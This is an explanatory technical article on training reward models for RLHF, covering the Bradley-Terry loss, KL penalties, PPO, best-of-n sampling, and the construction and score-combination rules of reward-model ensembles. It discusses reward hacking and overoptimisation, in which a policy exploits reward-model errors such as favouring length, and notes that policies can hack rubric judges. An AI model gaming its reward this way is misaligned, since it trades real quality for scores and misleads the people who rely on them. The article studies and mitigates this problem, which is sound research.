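# Training ensembles of reward models for RLHF, and alternatives to pairwise preference modelling

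## How a reward model is trained from pairs of responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes a response by sampling one token after another. Pretraining on a large body of text makes it good at continuing text, but doesn't necessarily make it good at answering requests. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF uses many such choices to learn how to score responses, then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

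In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reward model gives each response a score meant to measure how much people would prefer it. That score is estimated from limited data, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Some researchers therefore train an ensemble, a set of reward models used together, and others replace the pairwise method. Both groups start from the same standard procedure.

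### From comparisons to a policy

In the simplest form of the procedure, researchers sample two responses to a prompt from the policy and record which one a person prefers. They fit a reward model to many of these records, then train the policy to score well under that model. The method was first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, had people choose the best of four responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with people choosing between two summaries at a time.

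Most later work copies the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations (about 13,000 training prompts) to get a starting model. The contractors then ranked sampled responses to prompts from a set of 33,000, and the team trained the reward model on these rankings. In the last step, the policy answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model alone supplied the feedback. The contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

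### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A choice between two responses is not a score, so the procedure needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, derives it as follows. Suppose each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of A's score then gives

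P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns any difference of scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. Training looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimising, over all recorded pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

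If the reward model gives 1.5 to the response that the person chose and 0.5 to the other, the difference is 1. The predicted probability of the person's choice is then σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person had chosen the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to either score has size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a pair that the model already predicts well changes the model little.

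The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same result as 1.5 and 0.5, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. They also asked contractors to rank four to nine responses at once, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this overfitting.

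The usual reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by a small layer called the "head". At each token the network computes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and the head turns one such vector into a single score. Lambert describes the common choice of reading the score at the last token, where the hidden state can draw on the whole response. The loss applies only to that score. The head can also compute a score at the tenth token of a fifty-token response, but training doesn't make that score meaningful. The policy therefore receives a single reward for the whole response. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, for example, the reward model scored only finished summaries.

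### Raising the score: the KL penalty, PPO and best-of-n sampling

A policy trained only to raise the score can drift into text unlike anything in the comparisons. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the charge is 0.23. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing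 onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), a known result restated in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The smaller β is, the more strongly the policy favours higher-scoring responses. Suppose that the two responses scored 1.5 and 0.5 were equally likely at the start. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. With β at 0.1, it gives the first about 22,000 times as often (e^10). The gap in scores stood for only a 73% preference, but at this lower β the policy almost always chooses the first response over the second, even if the reward model was wrong to score it higher.

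Computing that optimal policy directly is infeasible because it would require scoring every possible response, so most of the work described here approximates it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. A value function predicts the final reward from a partly written response. PPO makes tokens more likely where the outcome was better than predicted and less likely where it was worse. It also limits how far one update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit is separate from the KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting model.

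Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy's weights alone. It draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward score. The procedure still amounts to a new policy, and the standard formula for its KL divergence from the original is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this gives 0.64, for n = 16 about 1.84, and for n = 1,000 about 5.9, so the distance grows slowly with n. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence for this model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat, which is often the case for long free-form text but not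 for short answers.

### Overoptimisation

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model, which are easy to find. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then examined the edits that also shortened them. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the researchers' larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy on that model can therefore reward unnecessary length.

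This results in overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a range of policies with PPO against an early reward model, varying β, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under stronger optimisation the labelers' preference for them dropped, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

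Human labels are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a larger "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement. Much later work has borrowed this design. Their gold model was the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how much the policy had actually improved.

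The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty weight. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and past twice that distance the policy scores worse than it did at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to data they already had. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may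 depend heavily on their settings.

They also asked why the score should fall at all. If a proxy's score were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting high-scoring responses would partly select for lucky noise, so the true reward would still rise, but by less than the proxy's score. They attribute the decline mainly to responses moving outside the range of the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops holding.

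Gao and colleagues note that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the proxy and gold models may well share errors that a human reader would catch. If they do, the experiments understate the problem. Still, the pattern has reappeared in other work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) again used a gold model and found that retraining the reward model during PPO beat any tuning of the KL weight alone.

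### Where laboratories still use learned reward models

Laboratories now train on several kinds of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so no preference model is needed. For tasks that are hard to check this way, DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has dropped reward models that output a single number. Instead, the policy itself acts as the judge and grades responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. NVIDIA still uses learned reward models for RLHF. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it ran RLHF as a separate stage after training on checkable rewards. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it runs the two together, sending each sample to a checker or a reward model. Its reward model for chat is generative, meaning a language model that writes out a judgement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes this type of model, which reasons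 about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that policies can also overfit or hack rubric judges.

### What a single score assumes

Giving each response a single score assumes that preferences are transitive. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, and the Bradley-Terry model also fixes the size of the gap. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the model must predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a preference cycle, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert traces the single score back to the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which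 derives a utility function from a few axioms, including transitivity. He argues that human preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of them. Elsewhere he calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. Both judgements can be right, since an approximation that works well on average may still be poor on the prompts where the axioms fail.

Using a single score also assumes that labelers share one standard. The reward model receives a prompt and a response, but no information about who is judging. If 60% of labelers prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, the best fit scores the brief answer about 0.4 higher, and the policy then learns to be brief with everyone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

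The score also does not indicate how uncertain the reward model is. A response similar to thousands in the training data and one unlike any of them may both score 1.5. The Bradley-Terry probability does not measure this uncertainty either. A prediction of 0.73 is an estimate of how often people would choose one response over another, and it does not show how reliable that estimate is.

### Doubt about the reward and disagreement between people

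A single reward model can predict 50%, with a score gap near zero, for two different reasons. One is epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the reward that comes from limited data and that more data would reduce. For example, if the prompt is a question about tax law in a language that rarely occurs in the comparisons, people who know the subject might all choose the same answer, but the model has too little data to learn which. The other is annotator disagreement, which is a real difference between people's preferences. If half the labelers like jokes in a reply and half do not, another ten thousand labels will not change the split.

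Early experiments show signs of both epistemic uncertainty and annotator disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of their reward models by about 1.1 percentage points, so more data reduced epistemic uncertainty, but slowly. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Their disagreements include lapses of attention as well as real differences in preference, so this figure is only a rough measure of the latter. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers from the training groups and 69.6% on the group left out. The drop is small, but the labelers had all passed the same screening test, and a wider public might differ much more.

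The spread of scores in an ensemble is calculated the same way however its members are trained, but it can represent either epistemic uncertainty or disagreement between people. If every member trains on the same comparisons and only the random details of training vary, a wide spread points to epistemic uncertainty, which is a reason to distrust a high score or collect more labels. If each member trains on the choices of a different group of people, a wide spread can mean that the groups want different things, and someone must then decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

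## Building the members of an ensemble

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Copies of one reward model trained on the same comparisons in the same order would all give a response the same score, so their agreement would be no evidence that the score was right. Members should agree where the comparisons clearly show which response is better and disagree where data are scarce. How close an ensemble comes to this depends on what varies between its members, how much of the network they share, and the training loss.

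### What differs between members

Ensembles were part of deep RLHF early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. They rescaled the rewards from several networks separately, then averaged them, using three networks by default. Each network trained on its own bootstrap sample of n comparisons, drawn at random with replacement from a database of n. Such a sample repeats some comparisons and misses about 37% of a large database (a fraction of 1/e). The team held out the same fraction to check each network for overfitting.

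Resampling may be unnecessary when every member starts from scratch. In simulated control tasks, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different random seeds alone gave a diverse set of reward functions. The seed sets a network's initial weights and usually the order in which it sees the data. Reward models for language instead start from a pretrained network, so every member inherits the same features, and a new fine-tuning seed changes only the scoring head's starting weights and the order of the comparisons.

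To separate these sources of variation, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then build some ensembles of five whose members shared a pretrained network and others whose members did not. Varying the pretraining seed gave the more robust ensembles, but it requires several pretrained networks, which few teams can afford to produce. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained networks.

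Resampling seems to matter more when members share most of their parameters. *POETS* (2026) reports experiments on ensembles of policies built as small adapters on a common network. Each member gave every training sample a random whole-number weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This has nearly the same effect as drawing with replacement, since about 37% of the samples get a weight of zero and some count two or three times. The policies needed this random weighting to stay diverse. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, which could behave differently.

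Members can also be trained on separate data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe earlier work in which two reward models were fitted to non-overlapping sets of comparisons, one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. However, each member then has fewer comparisons to train on and so learns less.

### How much of the network each member copies

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, measure the size of an ensemble by counting its weights. In their notation M is the number of weights in the transformer (the large pretrained network), L the number in a linear scoring head and A the number in an adapter. The table gives this count for five common designs with k members.

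| Design | What each member has to itself | Weights to store | Passes through the transformer per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full models | Everything | k(M + L) | k |
| LoRA adapters | An adapter and a linear head | M + kL + kA | k |
| Small heads on one network | A head | M + k heads | 1 |
| Dropout masks on the last hidden state | A random pattern of zeros | M + L | 1 |
| Bayesian linear head | Nothing: one head and one matrix replace the members | M + L + L² | 1 |

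For every design except the Bayesian head, the estimate and its uncertainty are the ordinary mean and standard deviation of the members' scores r₁ to r_k:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
spread = √[ Σ (r_i − mean)² / (k − 1) ].

Four members that score a response 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 have a mean of 1.0 and a spread of about 0.52.

In an ensemble of **full models**, each member is a complete reward model, trained and stored separately. At two bytes per weight, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and five of them take up 70, and during PPO the policy, its starting model and the value function need memory too. Zhang and colleagues did not have enough memory to run PPO with an ensemble of three full 7-billion-parameter models. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, measured training and scoring times for a network of 1.1 billion parameters. Training took about 4 hours for four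 models and 1 hour for one, and scoring a batch of 32 responses took 1,544 milliseconds for four models and 382 for one. Spreading the models over more GPUs would shorten these times.

**LoRA adapters.** A LoRA adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a large model whose own weights stay fixed. For a given weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. The adapter's rank is the length of the thin side of these matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 holds about 131,000, or under 1% as many. Adapters sharply reduce storage but not computation, because each one changes the hidden states inside the network, so each member needs its own pass. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of designs from ETH Zurich, uses eight adapters of rank 16 and stops at 4-billion-parameter models because of the computation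 required, though it takes the small-head design up to 32 billion. A higher rank leaves members more room to differ. In *POETS*, raising the rank from 16 to 256 steadily increased the diversity of the policies.

Ensemble members can share one transformer and differ only in their heads, small networks that each turn the transformer's last hidden state into a score. The transformer then runs only once per input. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each head has roughly 540,000 weights, so all 20 add about 11 million to a model of 8 billion. If the transformer stays frozen, a researcher can compute its hidden states once and train every head on the stored values.

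The heads need a hidden layer of their own. Fitting a linear head to fixed hidden states is logistic regression, and with plenty of comparisons its loss has a single minimum. Linear heads with different random starts would therefore converge on nearly the same weights. Even a head with hidden layers can only use what the hidden state contains. If the frozen network doesn't encode a difference between two responses, none of the 20 heads can use it, and the spread of their scores will be small. This may be why *RewardUQ* got much better results from heads on a network already fine-tuned as a reward model.

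**Dropout masks.** During training, dropout sets a random share of a layer's numbers to zero at each step. If it stays on when the model makes predictions, each random pattern of zeros, or mask, gives a slightly different score, so each mask can serve as an ensemble member. *RewardUQ* draws 20 masks and tries dropout rates from 1% to 10%. It computes the reward from a language model's own probabilities (the implicit reward, covered in a later section), so it has to recompute the probability of every token in the response for each mask.

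Dropout is cheap, but it is a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a linear head with weights θ_i, a hidden state with entries z_i and a dropout rate p, the spread over many masks is

√[ p/(1 − p) · Σ θ_i² z_i² ].

This formula does not include the number of comparisons, so more data can change the spread only by changing the weights. Raising p from 1% to 10% more than triples the spread.

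**A Bayesian linear head.** This design trains a single linear head and then calculates how far its weights could move without fitting the comparisons much worse. Before training, it treats the weights as draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. After training, it approximates what remains uncertain by another Gaussian, centred on the trained weights θ, a step called the Laplace approximation. For a response with hidden state z, the mean and spread are

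mean = θᵀz
spread = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. Each comparison adds to H along the direction in which its two hidden states differ. If the hidden state has only two entries and the compared responses differ mostly in the first, H might be a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. A response with z = (1, 0) then has a spread of 0.1, and one with z = (0, 1) has a spread of 1. Unlike the spread from the dropout formula, this spread shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate.

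The weight w is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted score gap. It is 0.25 when the model predicts an even split and about 0.02 when the gap is 4, so comparisons with a large predicted gap add little to the sum. The weights change whenever θ does, which would require recomputing the whole sum, so *RewardUQ* leaves them out. Since w never exceeds 0.25, leaving it out treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Where the data outweigh the prior, the resulting spread is at most half its correct size, so it's safer to use it for ranking responses by uncertainty than for stating how uncertain each one is.

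The Laplace step needs no change to training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a finished reward model with a frozen backbone and a head of about 512 parameters, so H has only about 262,000 entries. However, the method captures uncertainty only in the head, not in the features below it, much like an ensemble of heads on a frozen network.

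### Giving the members a common zero

The arbitrary zero point of a reward model does no harm when the model works alone, but it matters when several are compared, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. Take any reward model r and add a constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt x. For two responses y and y′,

[r(x, y) + C(x)] − [r(x, y′) + C(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

The constant cancels, so the loss is unchanged and nothing in the comparisons pushes two members towards the same C(x).

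Suppose two members score three responses to one prompt, and that the training data include a comparison in which people chose A over B.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Spread | Member 1, centred | Member 2, centred | Spread, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.1 |

The two members rank A and B identically and predict the same 73% preference, but their raw scores for each response differ by 3 points, which suggests serious doubt. Member 1 ranks C first and Member 2 ranks it last, yet their raw scores for C suggest no doubt. The spread of raw scores can therefore overstate or understate uncertainty. Averaging the two members still works, since it puts A one point above B, but as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, a median or minimum over members is meaningless when each member's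 scores include a different constant.

Their remedy is an extra term in the loss that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

γ · average of [r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]².

With γ at 0.01, the pair A and B adds a penalty of 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 to Member 1's loss and 0.01 × 9² = 0.81 to Member 2's, while both have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.31. Shifting all of a member's scores for the prompt until the pair sums to zero removes the penalty without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. Member 1's scores move down by 1.5 and Member 2's by 4.5, which gives the centred columns of the table.

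For a single pair, the term affects only the sum of the scores, not their difference. But if a prompt has one pair of excellent answers and another pair of poor ones, the term pulls both sums towards zero, which brings the scores of the excellent and poor answers closer together. This is a reason to keep γ small. The term also acts only on training prompts, so a member's constant may still drift on unfamiliar ones.

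Christiano and colleagues' rescaling removes one constant per network. That suited a robot with a single task, but it cannot correct a constant that changes with the prompt. Reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't have an arbitrary constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues combined them without adjustment.

The Bayesian head has a similar problem. Features that both responses in a pair share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel in z⁺ − z⁻ and add nothing to H. Only the prior limits the spread for these features, and with λ at 0.01, one unit of such a feature contributes a spread of 10. Applying the formula to the difference between two responses, z − z′, avoids this because the shared features cancel.

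### Holding each head near its random start

The usual way to stop a network from overfitting is to pull its weights towards zero. In an ensemble this pulls every head towards the same point, and the heads become alike exactly where the data are silent. The alternative is to pull each head towards its own random starting weights. The full loss for member k in *RewardUQ* is then

Bradley-Terry loss + (λ/d) · ‖θ_k − θ_k,start‖² + centring term,

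where θ_k stands for the d weights of that head and λ is the strength of the pull.

If a feature never varies in the comparisons, one head might start with a weight of 0.8 on it and another with −0.5. A penalty that pulls weights towards zero would shrink both and remove the disagreement. With a penalty that pulls weights towards their starting values, both stay where they are, and the heads' scores for a response with one unit of this feature have a spread of about 0.9. On features that the comparisons cover well, the Bradley-Terry loss outweighs the penalty and the heads agree.

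*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier form of the term for small heads on a frozen Gemini Nano model. It interprets each random start as a sample from a prior distribution over reward functions, or a guess made before seeing any data. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also uses small heads on a frozen transformer and includes the term to keep the members diverse.

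How much either extra term helps seems to depend on the base model. *RewardUQ* calls centring crucial and says that researchers often overlook it. But the paper also tested several strengths of both terms, with 20 small heads on each of ten base models. The best setting omitted the centring term for three models and the stay-near-start term for two, but never omitted both for the same model. This may be because a head held close to its start cannot drift far from zero, so the two terms have partly the same effect.

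### Low-cost ensembles and their successors

In 2024 two groups tested whether ensemble members that share most of their weights could replace full copies of the reward model when a policy trains against them. Zhang and colleagues used ensembles of three, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In their linear-layer ensemble, three linear heads share one transformer and train together with it. In their LoRA ensemble, each member has its own adapter. If each adapter has 20 million weights, three full models store about 21 billion weights, the LoRA ensemble 7.06 billion and the linear-layer ensemble 7 billion.

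LoRA adapters alone performed poorly because the transformer had never learned to predict rewards. The team therefore first trained the whole transformer with three linear heads on one set of comparisons, then froze it and trained an adapter and a head for each member on a second set. They averaged the members' scores and tested the results with best-of-n sampling, for n from 50 to 200, and with PPO. GPT-4 judged the responses against those of a GPT-3 baseline.

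All the ensembles beat a single reward model. The LoRA ensemble and the ensemble of full models did best with best-of-n, and the LoRA ensemble did best with PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, policies trained with PPO scored 4.35 ± 0.12 with the LoRA ensemble and 4.20 ± 0.10 with the linear-layer ensemble. This difference is small relative to the margins of error, so it is weak evidence that adapters are worth their extra passes. The paper also lists a score of 4.16 for an ensemble of full models, which is hard to interpret because the paper says elsewhere that this ensemble could not run under PPO.

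*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared a shared transformer with three linear heads to an ensemble of three full reward models. The reward models and policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score. The reward was the lowest of the three heads' scores, and PPO ran for 15 epochs (passes over the data) to provoke overoptimisation. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model reduced the fall and reached gold scores similar to the full ensemble's.

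The three-headed model trained for only one epoch, compared with nine for the full ensemble (three for each of its three members). Ahmed and colleagues had expected different random starts to give the heads enough diversity. The result is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because the two ensembles also differed in how long they trained, and the averages cover only three seeds.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of small multilayer heads on a single 9-billion-parameter Gemma transformer. The transformer is trained along with the heads, unlike in the same Google DeepMind group's 2024 design, and the whole reward model has about as many parameters as one with a single head. The system uses the heads' disagreement to choose which responses to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard RLHF pipeline that used 200,000.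 The labels came from a larger reward model that simulated human choices. The system also updated the policy continuously as labels arrived, so the heads account for only part of the gain.

Fu and Xue instead merge the members into one network after training. They copy certain layers of the transformer into eight "experts". One is always active, and a router chooses which of the other seven process each token. After training on preferences, they average the experts' weights into a single set of layers, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75 and fitting the remaining weights on 1,000 comparisons. Training takes about twice as long as for one reward model, but scoring takes the same time, 382 milliseconds per batch. Policies trained against their best version beat those trained against the average of four full models in 22.0% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with the rest tied. Policies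 trained against another version won 11.8% of comparisons with the same ensemble and lost 17.1%. The reward models were also weak. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary single model picked the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The merged network gives only one score, so it cannot flag responses on which its experts would have disagreed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model, on the grounds that running several takes too much compute when the policy is constantly producing new responses to score. The model is trained to output several quantiles of the reward. The median is used as the score, and the width of the interval around it as the uncertainty. Quantiles describe how much the reward varies among similar cases, and some of that variation may be annotator disagreement. A wide interval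 is therefore harder to interpret than a wide spread among ensemble members trained on the same comparisons.

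## Combining the members' scores into one reward

PPO and best-of-n sampling both need a single number for each response, so an ensemble needs a rule for combining its members' scores. The choice of rule matters mainly when the members disagree, because it then depends on an assumption about which members are wrong.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt, and their scores share a common zero, as the centring term is meant to ensure.

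Response A: 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −1.0
Response B: 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.0, 1.2

When four members score response A well above response B and the fifth scores it far below, the fifth score may reflect a flaw in A that the other four don't, or it may be an error.

### Five rules and what they assume

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The table applies all five rules to the example.

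| Rule | Reward | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + r_k) / k | 1.38 | 1.16 | A |
| Median | the middle score | 1.9 | 1.2 | A |
| Minimum | the lowest score | −1.0 | 1.0 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | mean − s | 0.04 | 1.05 | B |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | mean − λv, with λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.15 | B |

Here s is the spread from the previous section, calculated by dividing by k − 1. Coste and colleagues divide by k instead, so their variance is v = Σ (r_i − mean)² / k, which is 1.43 for A and 0.01 for B.

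The mean works well if the members' errors are independent and fall equally often on either side of the truth. Averaging k such errors reduces their typical size by a factor of √k. But training favours responses with high scores, so it can lead the policy to ones that a single member badly overrates. If one member gives a third response, C, a score of 8 and the other four give it 0, its mean is 1.6, which beats both A and B. Coste and colleagues therefore don't count the mean as a conservative rule.

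Taking the median relies on most members being roughly right about any given response. It gives C a reward of 0, so one member's mistaken high score can't earn a bad response a high reward. But A would still get 1.9 if the fifth member had scored it −100, because the median doesn't depend on how low a minority's scores are, even when the minority is right.

If the reward is the minimum of the members' scores, a response earns a high reward only when every member scores it highly. This prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response, and it requires no tuning. However, a single member that scores a good response too low sets its reward. The minimum also tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If scores are normally distributed around the true value, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below it, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

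The last two rules treat any disagreement as a sign of error, whether the outlying score is high or low. The variance penalty cuts C's reward to about −3.5, although no member scored it below 0. The weight λ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. In the example, any λ above about 0.15 switches the choice from A to B. Coste and colleagues found 0.5 best for best-of-n sampling, though many other values also worked. A weight tuned for one ensemble may not suit another whose scores are on a different scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. With λ still at 0.5, doubling the scores would widen B's lead over A from 0.49 to 2.41.

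None of these rules can correct an error that all the members share. If all five overrate long answers by the same amount, the variance doesn't change, and every rule passes the error on to the policy.

Recent theoretical work still uses the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over the implicit rewards of several trained policies. Because the zero point of each reward is arbitrary, the paper centres each policy's reward on data that the policy did not train on.

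### Deriving the rules from an adversary

Coste and colleagues chose their rules by intuition, and the rules don't show how large λ should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They imagine an adversary who reweights the members to make the response look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty for moving away from equal weights.

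Let q_i be the weight on member i, with the weights adding up to 1. The adversary minimises

Σ q_i r_i + β Σ q_i log(k q_i).

The first sum is the reweighted mean score. The second is the KL divergence of the weights from 1/k each, and β is the price per unit of divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to each q_i to zero, with a multiplier c to keep the total at 1, gives

r_i + β log(k q_i) + β − c = 0,

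so each weight is proportional to e^(−r_i/β), and low scores count for more. Write M for the average of e^(−r_i/β) over the members. Then log(k q_i) = −r_i/β − log M. Substituting this into the quantity that the adversary minimises cancels the scores and leaves the effective reward:

effective reward = −β log [ (1/k) Σ e^(−r_i/β) ].

For response A with β at 1, the adversary puts 83% of the weight on the fifth member. The reweighted mean is then −0.49, and adding the KL penalty of 0.92 gives an effective reward of about 0.42. The members' scores for B are nearly equal, so reweighting them barely changes B's effective reward, which is 1.15.

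When β is very large, the penalty on reweighting keeps the weights nearly equal, so the effective reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the effective reward becomes the minimum. For values in between, the effective reward is at least the minimum and at most β log k above it. In the example, the choice switches from A to B when β drops below about 3.7.

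The variance penalty comes from replacing the five separate scores with a Gaussian distribution of mean μ and variance σ². The average of e^(−r/β) over a Gaussian is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

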